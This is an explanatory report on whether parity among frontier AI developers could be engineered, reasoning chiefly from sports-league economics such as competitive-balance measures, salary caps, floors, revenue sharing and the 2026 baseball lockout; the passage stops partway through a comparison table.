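# Can Parity Among Frontier AI Developers Be Engineered and Maintained?

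## What parity among AI developers means and how it is measured

Frontier AI developers are at parity when the leading companies have similar underlying strength, so that a rival could realistically overtake whichever is in front. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The opposite of parity is lasting dominance, where the same competitor stays ahead over many generations of models. A multipolar world is one in which several independent developers or states hold comparable AI capability. The world can be multipolar among companies but not among states. For example, if five American firms were level and nobody elsewhere came close, the United States would be dominant even though the firms were at parity with each other.

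Interest in parity comes from a fear that, without it, one developer's small lead could grow until nobody was able to close it. Developers use their own models to help build the next ones, so the company with the best model may also improve fastest. The same argument applies to governments. Not everyone who holds this fear wants a close race, since a developer with close rivals has less time for safety work. But before that dispute comes the practical question of whether any rule could produce parity among the developers, and whether it would last.

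Professional sports leagues are the best-documented attempt to engineer parity among rivals. They have complete results, rule changes with known dates, and an academic literature that began in 1956 with the economist Simon Rottenberg's article on the market for baseball players. *Simon Rottenberg and Baseball, Then and Now* (Sanderson and Siegfried, 2006) calls it the first journal article in sports economics.

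### Why leagues want balance

Sports leagues have a commercial reason to keep their members close in ability. According to Sanderson and Siegfried's *Thinking About Competitive Balance* (2003), Rottenberg claimed that competitors must be roughly equal in ability if any of them is to succeed financially. This claim gave rise to the uncertainty-of-outcome hypothesis, which holds that spectators pay to see contests whose results they cannot foresee, so interest drops when one side is almost sure to win. Neale's *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports* (1964) added that sporting rivals jointly produce what they sell. The boxer Joe Louis, for example, could not earn a champion's purse without an opponent such as Max Schmeling. Rascher and Schwarz, in *Competitive Balance in Sports*, contrast this with ordinary business: Coca-Cola may wish that Pepsi would disappear, but the New York Yankees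 earn more when the Oakland A's are a good team.

Individual teams will not necessarily hold themselves back. El-Hodiri and Quirk (1971), in *An Economic Model of a Professional Sports League*, assumed that a home team's gate receipts rise with its chance of winning up to some point above one half, then fall. Every team then wants to be somewhat better than the rest, which is impossible for all of them, and a team in a large city gains more from extra talent than a team in a small one. In their model, profit-seeking teams end up equal only if their revenues respond to playing strength in much the same way. The usual case for league rules is therefore that members benefit from a balance that none of them will create alone. But even the league may not want full equality, because, as Zimbalist (2002) notes in *Competitive Balance in Sports Leagues*, total revenue is highest when teams from large,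 rich and enthusiastic cities win more often.

Studies disagree about whether spectators want balanced contests. *Contest Outcome Uncertainty and Fan Decisions* (Collins and Humphreys, 2022) gathered more than 500 estimates from 97 papers and found no consensus. The results leaned slightly towards the view that home fans prefer lopsided games to even ones because they so dislike losing when they expected to win. *The Louis-Schmelling Paradox and the League Standing Effect Reconsidered* (Humphreys and Zhou, 2014) tested Neale's ideas on about 12,000 baseball games from 2006 to 2010 and found that crowds were no larger when the standings were closer or changed more often.

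Much of this literature relies on simple regressions, however, and one study with a stronger design suggests the opposite. *Consuming Contests* (Ferguson and Lakhani, 2023) treats player injuries in the Australian Football League as a natural experiment, because they shift the odds of a match. A one-standard-deviation increase in uncertainty about the outcome raised attendance by 11.2% on average. *Competitive balance and demand for European men's football* (Van der Burg, 2023) suggests a way to reconcile some of the findings. A loss of balance may reduce demand only slightly until balance falls below a minimum level, and greatly below it.

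Little of this reasoning carries over to AI. Customers of an AI company benefit from competition on price and quality, but they aren't paying to watch a close contest, so a developer that left its rivals far behind would not lose customers for that reason. In that respect AI developers resemble Coca-Cola and Pepsi. The case for parity has to rest on public reasons, such as the danger of concentrated power, and developers have no shared gate receipts to compensate them for accepting a limit.

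### Three things called balance

Sports economists use "competitive balance" for how equal the teams in a league are, and the phrase covers several facts that can move separately.

Balance in a sports league can mean equality within a season, which is how tightly the final standings bunch together, or turnover at the top. A league could have a close finish every year and still have the same champion each time. Van der Burg counts 31 different clubs that won the top division in England, Italy, Spain, Germany or France in the 25 seasons between 1997 and 2022, against 48 between 1946 and 1971. This count measures turnover but not the gap between first and second place. *A new method for comparing rankings through complex networks* (Criado, García and colleagues, 2013) describes two measures that use the whole table. Churn adds up how many places teams move between one season and the next, as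 a share of the maximum possible, so a high value indicates balance. Kendall's rank correlation compares the order of the teams in two seasons, so a low value indicates balance.

The remaining distinction is between underlying strength and luck. In sport, the best team does not always win, so surprising results may hide large differences in ability. Parity among AI developers means similar strength, but the public mostly sees results. Three developers might take turns at the top of a leaderboard because they release models in different months. If one of them held most of the compute, the computing power used to research, train and run models, the changes of leader would make the field look more equal than it was.

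Perfect equality is too strict a test of parity. In *An interpretable and probabilistic competitive balance metric for sports leagues*, Vassoler and Vaz-de-Melo (2025) examined 1,539 seasons in 175 leagues and found that only 5% were consistent with perfect balance from start to finish. A panel on baseball's finances, which Zimbalist quotes, set a more useful standard, under which balance exists when "every well-run club has a regularly recurring hope of reaching postseason play." The definition of parity used for AI developers similarly requires that those behind have a realistic chance of overtaking those ahead.

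### The Noll–Scully ratio

The most common measure of equality within a season starts from the standard deviation of the teams' win percentages, written σ. Some of that spread is luck. If every game were a coin flip, a team's record over N games would still vary around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. The Noll–Scully ratio divides the actual spread by this ideal one:

Noll–Scully ratio = σ / (0.5 / √N)

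A value of 1 is what a league of equal teams would produce on average, and higher values indicate more inequality.

Suppose two leagues both have a standard deviation of win rates of 0.15. In one, each team plays 17 games, as in the National Football League (NFL). Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.121, so the ratio of actual to luck is 0.15/0.121, or about 1.24. In the other, each team plays 82 games, as in the National Basketball Association (NBA). Luck alone would produce 0.055, so the ratio is about 2.72. The same spread is close to what equal teams would produce over 17 games but is clear evidence of inequality over 82.

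However, the ratio overcorrects when used to compare leagues whose seasons differ in length. Luck averages out over a long season but differences in strength do not, so the ratio rises with the number of games even if the teams stay equally unequal. If teams' true chances of winning have a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected ratio is about 1.3 over 17 games, 2.1 over 82 and 2.7 over the 162 games of a baseball season. Doria and Nalebuff (2021), in *Measuring competitive balance in sports*, built measures without this bias. Under these measures, the NFL went from the most balanced of the major American leagues to a tie for the least balanced, and baseball became the most balanced.

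In the example, removing the variance due to luck leaves a spread in true strength of about 0.09 for the short-season league and 0.14 for the long-season league. The long-season league is still less equal, but by a factor of about one and a half, compared with more than two based on the ratios. The Noll–Scully ratio is safest for tracking one league over time while its season length stays the same.

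The Noll–Scully ratio also cannot show how far ability decides results. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) studied an esports competition that shortened its matches. Measures of the link between ability and outcome fell further than the shorter format alone would explain. The Noll–Scully ratio fell from 1.403 to 1.341, about what fewer rounds would imply, so it did not reflect the extra decline.

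### The Herfindahl index

Economists borrowed the second standard measure from the study of markets. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares of all competitors:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The shares may be of wins, revenue, compute or anything else that adds up to a whole. With n competitors, the index ranges from 1/n, when all shares are equal, to 1, when one competitor holds the whole. Competition authorities usually multiply it by 10,000. On that scale, the United States merger guidelines count a market as unconcentrated below 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800 (Moreno-Ternero, Pawlowski and Weber, 2024, *Domestic Competitive Balance and International Success*).

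These bands mislead in a field with few members. Four developers with a quarter of the market each would score 2,500, while one developer with 40% and twelve others with 5% each would score 1,900. The index rates the four equal developers as the more concentrated market because it combines the number of competitors with how unequal they are. A fairer measure of equality is how far the index lies above its minimum for n developers (1/n, with shares written as fractions), divided by the largest possible gap. On that scale, the four equal developers score 0 and the other market scores 0.12.

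The Herfindahl index needs a further adjustment for sports leagues because a team can win only the games it plays. In a league of 30 teams that all play one another equally often, the index for shares of wins can range only from 0.033 to about 0.045. *Market Size Disparity Moderates Competitive Balance Interventions in US Sports Leagues* (Davis, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) rescales the index to account for this narrow range. The choice of measure can also change how leagues rank. In the paper's data on the four major North American leagues from 1967 to 2023, the NFL is the most equal by the Noll–Scully ratio and the least equal by the rescaled Herfindahl index.

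### How much a result reveals about strength

*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimated that the strongest team finishes the regular season with the best record about 30% of the time in baseball, American football and ice hockey, and 45% of the time in basketball. The weaker side wins about 37% of games in both the NFL and the NBA, so the NBA's longer season accounts for most of the difference between the two. A champion is therefore often not the strongest team, so a new champion is weak evidence that the order of strength has changed.

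Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win*, estimated team strength from betting odds rather than game results. They removed the bookmaker's margin from each game's odds to get the probability that the home team would win, then estimated the team strengths that best fit these probabilities, letting each strength change from week to week and season to season. Differences in talent were largest in the NBA, while a typical game in baseball or ice hockey was much closer to a coin flip. Wolfson and Koopmeiners (2015), in *Who's good this year*, estimated that an NFL game carries about four times as much information for predicting other games as an NBA game does, and about 65 times as much as a baseball game.

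AI has no fixed schedule and no agreed equivalent of a game, so nobody can compute a Noll–Scully ratio for it in the ordinary way. Chance has little effect on the score itself when a benchmark has thousands of questions, but luck still affects rankings through the timing of releases, the success of costly training runs, and the abilities the benchmark happens to test. Shares of compute and composite scores over several generations of models are therefore better evidence of a developer's strength than who ranks first this month.

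The unit matters too. If progress speeds up, a developer that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability.

### The rules leagues use

A balance mechanism is a rule that a league adopts to narrow the gap between its members. Most of these rules apply to money or players. Formula One also limits the wind-tunnel testing and simulation that teams use to develop their cars. In AI, the closest equivalent of these resources is often compute, though talent, models and profits also have counterparts in sports leagues.

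| Mechanism | What it does in sport | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Sets the most that each team may spend on an input, usually players | A ceiling on the compute each developer may use for research or training |
| Floor | Sets the least that each team must spend | A guaranteed minimum of compute for each developer |
| Luxury tax | Charges teams for spending above a threshold but leaves the spending allowed | A charge on compute above a threshold |
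| Revenue sharing | Moves income from richer teams to poorer ones, often through a common pool | Shared profits, or shared models and research results |
| Reverse-order draft | Gives the weakest teams first choice of new players | Priority access to new chips for developers that have fallen behind |
| Sliding-scale allotment | Gives a team less testing time the higher it ranks | A ration of research compute that shrinks as a developer's rank rises |

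Sports league rules and their AI counterparts match less closely than a table suggests. A salary floor forces a reluctant team owner to spend, but a trailing AI developer usually wants more compute than it can get, so a floor for AI would have to supply the chips or the money. A player can play for only one team at a time, and a chip can serve only one developer at a time, but a company can give a rival a copy of its model and keep using the original.

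Leagues also care mainly about relative strength. If a cap made every team 10% worse, the standings would not change. In AI, the absolute level of capability matters too. Holding back the leader could produce the same degree of parity as helping the others catch up, but helping the others would put more capable systems in more hands.

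## Baseball: free agency, revenue sharing and a luxury tax

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in the United States and Canada, has tried several ways to keep rich clubs from dominating. For about a century it stopped players from changing clubs by choice. Later it moved revenue from rich clubs to poor ones and taxed high payrolls, but it has never had a salary cap. Baseball was the first sport in which economists studied whether such rules change who wins, and the answer depends on details of the market that a rule-maker could easily miss.

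### From the reserve clause to the luxury tax

From the late nineteenth century until the 1970s, every player's contract contained a reserve clause, which let the club renew the contract for another year. Clubs held that each renewal carried the same right to renew again, so a player belonged to one club for life unless it sold, traded or released him. *Theory of the Perfect Game* (Vrooman, 2009) describes this as monopsony, a market with only one buyer, in which clubs could pay a player less than the revenue he brought in because he had nobody else to bargain with. Owners said the clause protected poorer clubs, which would otherwise lose their best players to clubs in the biggest cities.

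In 1975 an arbitrator, Peter Seitz, ruled that the clause allowed only one renewal. In 1976 the owners and the players' union agreed that a player with six years of major-league service could become a free agent and sign with any club. Players with less service stayed under their clubs' control. This matters for balance because a poor club that finds a good young player can keep him for six seasons at well below the open-market price.

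Owners tried to get a salary cap in 1994. The players went on strike for seven and a half months, and the season ended without a World Series, the championship final. Baseball adopted a broader system of revenue sharing in 1996 and a luxury tax in 1997. The tax lapsed after 1999 and returned in 2003.

### The invariance principle

Rottenberg's 1956 article disputed the owners' defence of the reserve clause, arguing that it did not keep stars in small cities because clubs could sell players' contracts to one another. Suppose a star would add $1 million a year to a small-city club's revenue and $3 million to a big-city club's. Under the reserve clause, the small club gains by selling him for any price between the two. Under free agency, the big club outbids the small one. He ends up in the big city either way, and the rule affects only whether the small club's owner or the player collects the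 money.

This is the invariance principle, which holds that when an input can be traded, its first owner does not affect who ends up using it. It anticipated the Coase theorem of 1960, which makes the same claim about any right that people can bargain over without cost. The principle also applies to a reverse-order draft, since a weak team can sell the player it picks, and it would apply to AI compute if developers could resell it. Rottenberg still expected the profit motive to keep one club from collecting every star, because another star adds less to the income of a team that already wins most of its games.

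If the principle is right, free agency should have raised players' pay without changing which clubs had the talent. Zimbalist describes a test by the economist Daniel Marburger that compared players' moves before and after 1976. Clubs in MLB's two leagues, the American League and the National League, did not then play each other during the regular season. A club that sold a star within its own league strengthened a direct rival, so it had reason to ask a higher price than it would from a club in the other league. A free agent could ignore the harm to his old club. Marburger therefore predicted that a larger share of moves would stay within the same league once players controlled their own services. A probit regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes, supported the prediction.

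So the first owner affected where some players went, contrary to the strict form of the principle. But Marburger's result does not show that rich clubs gained, because players could move more often between clubs in the same half without changing the split of talent between large and small cities.

Daly and Moore (1981) made a more basic objection, which Zimbalist also reports. They argued that transaction costs, and the harm one club's sales could do to others, had limited the sale of players. If contracts did not go to the highest bidder, the reserve clause and the draft did make teams more equal. The dispute is therefore about how freely players moved between clubs, which theory alone cannot settle.

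Some evidence on payrolls supports Rottenberg. Hall, Szymanski and Zimbalist tested whether a club's past payroll helped predict its later results after accounting for its past results. They found no sign of this for 1980 to 1994. From 1995, payroll and results each helped predict the other. If free agency alone had let rich clubs buy success, the effect should have appeared in the 1980s.

### A league of two clubs

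In 1995 the economists Rodney Fort and James Quirk extended the argument to revenue sharing. A league of two clubs is enough to follow their reasoning. The amount of talent is fixed, and w is the share held by the club in the bigger market. A club's marginal revenue is the rate at which its income rises as it adds talent:

Big club: 100 − 100w

Small club: 80 − 100(1 − w) = 100w − 20

Both fall as a club gets stronger, because another win is worth less to a team that already wins often. The clubs bid against each other until talent is worth the same to both:

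100 − 100w = 100w − 20, so w = 0.6

At that point both marginal revenues equal 40, which is the price of talent. The big club has 60% of the talent and pays 24 for it, while the small club pays 16. Their total revenues are 42 and 24, so their profits are 18 and 8.

The invariance principle can be seen when a rule first divides the talent equally, at w = 0.5. The marginal unit of talent is then worth 50 to the big club and 30 to the small one, so both owners gain from a sale at any price in between. Further sales benefit both until w reaches 0.6.

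Now let each club keep 80% of its home revenue and give 20% to the visitor. When the big club adds talent, it keeps only 80% of the extra income. It also loses 20% of whatever the small club's home revenue falls by. The marginal revenues become:

Big club: 0.8 × (100 − 100w) − 0.2 × (100w − 20)

Small club: 0.8 × (100w − 20) − 0.2 × (100 − 100w)

These are equal only where the original marginal revenues were equal, so w stays at 0.6 and sharing doesn't change the competitive balance. The price of talent falls from 40 to 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 24. The players' total pay drops by 16, and the owners' total profit rises by the same amount. The big club's profit goes from 18 to 24 and the small club's from 8 to 18.

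Sharing gives the small club more money but no more reason to spend it on players, because winning now earns the club less. An even split would also lower the league's combined revenue, from 66 at w = 0.6 to 65 at w = 0.5.

### When sharing changes the balance

Fort and Quirk's result requires a fixed supply of talent and owners who care only about profit. Szymanski and Késenne (2004) dropped the assumption of fixed supply with European football in mind, where a club can hire from abroad at the going wage without taking a player from a domestic rival. Vrooman explains that in this setting a unit of talent raises a club's share of wins more when its opponent is strong, which favours the weaker club. With the same revenue figures, sharing 20% of home revenue raises w from 0.556 to 0.568, making the league slightly less equal.

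Sharing does this because it weakens the small club's incentive more. Each club now bears part of the revenue its wins take from the other, and the small club's wins take more because the other club's market is richer. At the starting point, sharing cuts the small club's marginal revenue by 45% and the big club's by 36%. Baseball is closer to the fixed-supply case than European football is, but some of its talent comes from outside. *MLB officially locks out players; labor fight risks 2027 season* (Brandt and Blum, 2026) reports that clubs committed over $200 million that autumn to players from Japan, compared with more than $2.1 billion for MLB's own free agents.

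Revenue sharing has a different effect when owners want wins more than profit. Suppose the supply of talent is fixed and both owners spend everything they earn on players. Without sharing, the big club ends up with 70% of the talent, which makes the league more lopsided than it would be with profit-seeking owners. Sharing 20% of home revenue cuts the big club's share of talent to about 57%, because the small club spends the extra money on players instead of keeping it. Total player pay does not fall, since all the revenue still goes to players.

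Vrooman argues that real owners are closer to this second type, and the best evidence is players' pay. In his worked example with profit-seeking owners, players receive 57% of league revenue when clubs share nothing. If clubs pooled 40% of their revenue, roughly what Vrooman says baseball was sharing in 2007, that would fall to about 34%. Players were actually getting around 60%. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but a gap this wide is hard to reconcile with owners who care only about profit.

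Vrooman also concludes from the four major North American leagues that revenue sharing increases balance, with or without a salary cap. This evidence is weaker because the leagues differ in many ways besides how they share revenue, and their ranking by balance changes with the measure used.

The effect of revenue sharing also depends on the formula. Zimbalist judged that baseball's 1996 system made competitive balance worse because it gave roughly the bottom half of clubs an incentive to keep payroll low. If a club's payment shrinks as its own revenue grows, the club can lose much of the income from a better team, so its owner may prefer to field a cheap team and collect the payment.

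A luxury tax affects the big club directly. In the two-club league with profit-seeking owners and no revenue sharing, a 20% tax on payroll above 20 cuts the big club's share of talent from 60% to 56%. The tax raises almost no money, because the big club's payroll ends up only just above the threshold. A 50% tax would make the big club keep its payroll exactly at the threshold, so the tax would work as a payroll cap.

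Revenue sharing can undo the balance created by a payroll cap, but it can improve balance when there is a payroll floor. In the same league, a cap of 15 produces an even split, with talent priced at 30. Adding 20% sharing lowers the price so much that the big club can hold 60% of the talent for 14.4, which is under the cap. With a floor of 12, sharing lowers the big club's share of the talent from 60% to 56%, because the small club can no longer respond by cutting its payroll.

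| Two-club league | Big club's share of talent, no sharing | Big club's share, 20% sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking owners, fixed supply of talent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Profit-seeking owners, talent available from outside at a set wage | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Win-seeking owners, fixed supply | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Profit-seeking owners, fixed supply, cap of 15 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Profit-seeking owners, fixed supply, floor of 12 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
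| Profit-seeking owners, fixed supply, cap of 15 and floor of 12 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Vrooman (2011), in *Two to Tango*, concludes that revenue sharing balances a profit-seeking league only if the league also sets a minimum payroll. One weakness of a cap is that it gives the big club a strong reason to look for a way round it. With the cap of 15 and no sharing, another unit of talent would be worth 50 to the big club and cost it only 30.

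### Payrolls and titles

Baseball teams' payrolls began to predict their results in the mid-1990s, and the connection was soon very strong. According to league figures cited by Zimbalist, only four teams from the bottom half of payrolls reached the playoffs from 1995 to 2001, and together they won 5 of the 224 playoff games. Winning had also become more valuable. Zimbalist estimated that one more win brought the average club about $28,000 a year in ticket revenue between 1950 and 1965, and about $315,000 between 1985 and 2000, without adjusting for inflation.

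Titles have since gone to a fairly wide range of clubs, with nine winning the World Series in the 12 seasons from 2015 to 2026. The Los Angeles Dodgers won three of those titles, in 2020, 2024 and 2025, becoming the first club to win consecutive titles since the New York Yankees of 1998 to 2000. A short playoff series involves a lot of luck, though, and the Dodgers look more dominant over whole seasons, having reached the playoffs every year since 2013.

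The 2026 season did not follow the payroll rankings. The Milwaukee Brewers knocked out the Dodgers and then beat the Tampa Bay Rays for the title. *Rays-Brewers* (Berrouard, 2026) ranks Milwaukee's payroll 19th of 30 and Tampa Bay's 25th. *Two of MLB's smallest spenders will meet in the World Series* (Blum, 2026) points out that the Dodgers, Yankees and New York Mets had each spent more than the combined total for the Brewers, the Rays and another semi-finalist, the Cleveland Guardians. Milwaukee also won 103 regular-season games, the most in baseball (*How to sound smart when discussing the World Series matchup*, 2026), so its success was not just luck in October.

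One season is not enough to show that money no longer matters. That season's World Series was the first since 1991 between two clubs from the bottom half of payrolls. If payroll had no connection with success, about one in four of the 33 Series played from 1992 to 2025 would also have been between two such clubs. Part of the connection arises because successful clubs have to pay more to keep their players. Even so, the record fits a league in which a well-run poor club can win but starts with a clear disadvantage.

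The luxury tax has not stopped the richest clubs from spending heavily and winning. Under the labour agreement that expired in December 2026, clubs paid tax on payroll above a threshold, set at $244 million in the final year. The rate started at 20% and rose to as much as 110% for clubs that exceeded the threshold in consecutive years or by larger amounts. At the top rate, adding a player with a $10 million salary cost a club $21 million. The Dodgers paid more than $100 million in tax for 2024 and won the title again the next year.

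Clubs can reduce the tax by deferring pay. The best-known example is the ten-year, $700 million contract that Shohei Ohtani signed with the Dodgers in December 2023. He receives $2 million in each year of the contract, and the club pays the other $68 million ten years later without interest. For tax purposes, MLB converts the later payment into its present value. At an interest rate of about 4.4%, $68 million in ten years is worth about $44 million today, so the contract counts for about $46 million a year instead of $70 million. At the top tax rate, this would save the club about $26 million a year.

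Deferral is less of a loophole than it appears from these figures, because money paid ten years late is worth less. A contract that paid Ohtani $46 million a year straight away would have incurred the same tax. The club benefits by being able to offer a very large headline sum and put off most of the cost.

### The lockout of 2026

Talks on a new labour agreement began in May 2026, with the owners asking for the salary cap they had failed to get in 1994. Their November proposal would set a cap of $258.2 million and a floor of $180.2 million from 2028 (DiamondCentric, *MLB's New Salary Cap Proposal Could Make Looming Lockout Even More Complicated*, 2026). Hale's *MLB Salary Cap and Floor* (2026) lists two further terms: an even split of defined baseball revenue between owners and players, and equal sharing of all local media revenue among the 30 clubs.

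The proposal would greatly narrow the range of spending. The league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, put the gap between the highest and lowest spenders in 2026 at $451 million, according to Inquisitr's *MLB takes $258.2 million salary cap pitch to fans as lockout begins* (2026). The gap between a club at the cap and one at the floor would be $78 million, although the first could still outspend the second by 43%. The floor is important because equal sharing of local media revenue would weaken clubs' financial reasons to win, and in the two-club league a cap without a floor fails when those reasons are weak. Baseball has never had a cap, so any estimate of its effect has to come from leagues that have one.

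The players object first to the effect on pay. Bruce Meyer, the union's interim head, said the plan would greatly reduce their earnings, weaken free agency, end truly guaranteed contracts and make every dollar for one player come "directly out of a teammate's pocket". The union says players now receive more than 55% of revenue as the owners define it, so an even split would cut their share. The owners dispute that figure.

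On competitive balance, the union points out that three of the last four teams in the 2026 playoffs had small payrolls. Manfred had argued in July that such exceptions did not amount to parity. Scott Boras, the leading players' agent, called competitive balance a smokescreen and said the owners wanted fixed costs in order to raise the value of their clubs.

Both sides could be right. In the two-club league, a cap of 15 on its own makes the teams equal, cuts total pay from 40 to 30 and raises both owners' profits. The same rule can therefore improve balance and transfer money from players to owners, and evidence of one effect is not evidence for or against the other. The dispute also shows that baseball's owners, who have a commissioner, a rulebook and control of the schedule and stadiums, still need the players' agreement to limit their pay.

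Negotiations broke off on 1 December after 25 sessions, a few hours before the old agreement expired. Feinsand (2026) reports in *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* that the owners locked the players out at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 2 December, with no further meetings planned. A lockout freezes signings and trades and bars players from club facilities. The league had sued the union the week before to head off a possible antitrust case.

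By 4 December the two sides had not arranged another meeting, and they may not resume talks until the new year. Brandt and Blum expected no significant progress on money before mid-February, when spring training is due to start. Opening day is scheduled for 24 March 2027.

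## American football and ice hockey: salary caps with salary floors

The NFL and the National Hockey League (NHL) already have the salary cap and floor that baseball's owners want. The NFL has capped payrolls since 1994, and the NHL has since 2005–06, after a lockout cancelled the whole previous season. Both use a hard cap, which teams may not exceed, while basketball's soft cap has many exceptions. Both also set a minimum payroll, so they are the best places to study the combined effect of a cap and a floor.

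### How the two caps work

The NFL's cap depends on the league's expected revenue, so it usually rises each year. The NFL set it at $301.2 million per team for 2026, up from $279.2 million in 2025. The only season since 1994 without a cap was 2010, after the owners opted out of the labour agreement.

The NFL's floor applies over several seasons at a time. According to *How is the salary cap adjusted*, a guide from the players' union (NFLPA), each team must spend an average of 90% of the cap over 2024–2026, and the league as a whole must spend 95%. The caps for those three seasons total $835.8 million, so each team must spend at least $752 million. A team that falls short saves nothing, because it must pay the difference directly to its players under the contract text in Over the Cap's *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*.

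The floor is measured in cash, but for the cap a team can spread a signing bonus over the length of the contract, so a $50 million bonus on a five-year deal counts as $10 million a year. A team can therefore pay out more than the cap in one season if it leaves room in later ones. Rascher and Schwarz report that nine teams had payrolls above the cap in 2005. Teams can also spend less than the floor. Rascher and Schwarz quote a message from the New Orleans quarterback Drew Brees to his teammates, complaining that Kansas City had spent only 67% of the cap in 2009. The agreed floor that year was close to 88%.

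Hockey allows a wider range of payrolls than football. The players' union and the league jointly announced a lower limit of $76.9 million and an upper limit of $104.0 million for 2026–27, each about 15% from the midpoint (NHLPA, 2026). A hockey team at the cap can outspend one at the floor by 35%, compared with about 11% over a three-year period in the NFL. Aird & Berlis' *Newly Ratified NHL-NHLPA Collective Bargaining Agreement*, a law firm's commentary, nonetheless calls the NHL system perhaps the most restrictive in major North American sport, although teams can temporarily exceed the cap when a player has a long-term injury.

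The caps restrain teams. In *Fundamentals and Institutional Choice in US Sports Leagues*, Gonzalez-Eiras, Harmon and Rossi (2020) count 6 to 18 NFL teams and 5 to 13 NHL teams as constrained by the cap between 2011 and 2015.

### Why a floor should help

Revenue sharing lets a profit-seeking owner keep the money. Rascher and Schwarz give the example of baseball's Milwaukee Brewers, who received about $8.2 million a year under the league's new sharing plan, more than any other club, but cut their payroll from about $50 million to $40 million.

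A salary floor keeps teams from saving the money instead of spending it on players, and a cap keeps the richest teams from getting too far ahead. In the two-club model used for baseball, revenue sharing undid a cap's effect, but a floor limited the damage. The league may lose some revenue because big-city teams win less often than would be most profitable. Rascher and Schwarz expect players' pay to fall more than revenue, which would leave the owners better off.

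Totty and Owens (2011), in *Salary Caps and Competitive Balance in Professional Sports Leagues*, doubt that a cap should change anything. They rely on Rottenberg's invariance principle, since a cap does not change which team gains most from a star. But a hard cap limits the whole payroll, so a team at the limit cannot pay more. Their argument is stronger for things a cap leaves out, such as the extra outside income a player may earn in a big city or a rich owner's spending on coaches and facilities.

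### A test across four leagues

Davis and colleagues ran the broadest test of these rules, comparing the NFL, the NHL, the NBA and MLB from 1967 to 2023. They examined whether a rule works differently when teams' home markets are more unequal. They measured this inequality as the standard deviation of the populations of teams' metropolitan areas, as a percentage of the average population. It averaged 48.5% in MLB and between 66% and 69% in the other three leagues.

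Their method is a two-way fixed-effects regression, which gives each league its own baseline and each year its own shift. The estimates then come from how a league changed after it adopted a rule, compared with what happened in the other leagues at the same time. In simplified form:

Imbalance = league effect + year effect + a × rule + b × disparity + c × (rule × disparity)

If c is not zero, the rule's effect depends on how unequal the markets are. The full version includes revenue sharing, caps, floors and luxury taxes together and covers 227 league-seasons. Davis and colleagues ran it on three measures of the spread of teams' records within a season: the Noll–Scully ratio, the rescaled Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all records are equal and rises with inequality.

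Combining a salary cap with a floor was associated with better competitive balance where markets were similar, and with no improvement or worse balance where markets were very unequal. The estimated effect on the Noll–Scully ratio, which is lower when a league is more balanced, changes sign at a market disparity of about 58 or 59, between baseball's average and those of the other leagues. In baseball, a cap with a floor set at 75% of the cap would lower the ratio by 0.54, or about 1.95 standard deviations of its normal variation. At the NFL's level of disparity, the same rules would raise the ratio by 0.57.

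Revenue sharing's only significant effect was on the Noll–Scully ratio in baseball, where it was associated with worse balance. Luxury taxes were associated with a rise of 0.31 to 0.34 in the ratio at the disparity levels of the three more unequal leagues, and had no clear effect in baseball. But the NFL and NHL have never had a luxury tax, so the evidence for the high-disparity result comes from basketball alone.

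These estimates could reflect coincidence if leagues adopted the rules when balance was already changing. Davis and colleagues therefore reran the regression 1,000 times with random adoption dates and counted how often these gave a result at least as large as the real one. This happened in about 3% to 4% of runs for the interaction between floors and disparity, depending on the measure of balance, compared with 6% to 17% for caps and 20% to 54% for luxury taxes. They conclude that the floor accounts for the package's effect on balance. That is plausible but hard to establish, because the NFL and NHL each introduced a cap and a floor together, and only the NBA had a cap without a floor for some years.

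The large effects forecast for baseball are quite uncertain because they extend a pattern from other leagues to one where nobody has observed these rules in effect. They are also too large to take literally. Baseball's Noll–Scully ratio averaged 1.81, and the predicted fall of 0.54 would take it to 1.27, below the 1.40 of its most balanced season in the data. The predicted fall of 0.108 in the Herfindahl index is larger than the highest value baseball recorded in 57 seasons, so the index would have to become negative, which is impossible.

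Davis and colleagues describe their results as associations, since the four leagues chose their own rules and may have done so because balance was poor. The outcomes measure only the spread of records within a season, so they cannot show whether the same teams dominate from year to year. The main results for each league use its average disparity since 1967. Disparity has fallen in all four leagues over that period, so the estimates may be too pessimistic about the NFL and NHL today.

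The pattern is also strange in theory, because a cap should restrain the richest teams most where markets are most unequal, yet the study finds that it fails there.

### A study that found no benefit

Totty and Owens studied only the three leagues with caps (the NBA, NFL and NHL), using 94 league-seasons from 1978–79 to 2009–10. Caps were associated with a rise of 0.47 in the Noll–Scully ratio, which indicates worse competitive balance. Almost all of this came from the NBA, where the rise was 0.80. The estimates for the NFL and NHL were small and not statistically significant, and the NHL had played only five seasons under its cap. A second measure, based on the Herfindahl index, showed no overall effect.

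Totty and Owens did find that revenue sharing improved balance in every version of their analysis, by about 0.6 to 0.8 on the Noll–Scully ratio. This contradicts Davis and colleagues, but the two studies measured sharing differently. Totty and Owens recorded only whether a league had it, while Davis and colleagues used the percentage of local revenue that teams pooled. The earlier study also did not control for changes that affected all the leagues in the same year.

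A more serious problem is that Totty and Owens controlled for the spread of points scored and conceded, as a stand-in for the distribution of talent. If a cap makes teams more equal, their points should become more equal too, so controlling for that spread removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

Despite these differences, neither study found that caps improved balance within seasons in the leagues that have them. The favourable result in Davis and colleagues is a forecast for baseball, which has no salary cap.

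### Is the NFL really so balanced?

Of the four leagues, the NFL has the lowest average Noll–Scully ratio and the most unequal markets. The ratio tends to be lower in leagues with short seasons, so this is weaker evidence for the success of the NFL's rules than it seems. The first four columns of figures below are averages from Davis and colleagues for 1967 to 2023. The last column removes the variance due to luck, assuming seasons of 16 games in the NFL, 162 in MLB and 82 in the other two leagues.

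| League | Noll–Scully ratio | Rescaled Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient | Market disparity | Spread in true win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 1.55 | 0.435 | 0.229 | 68.4 | 0.15 |
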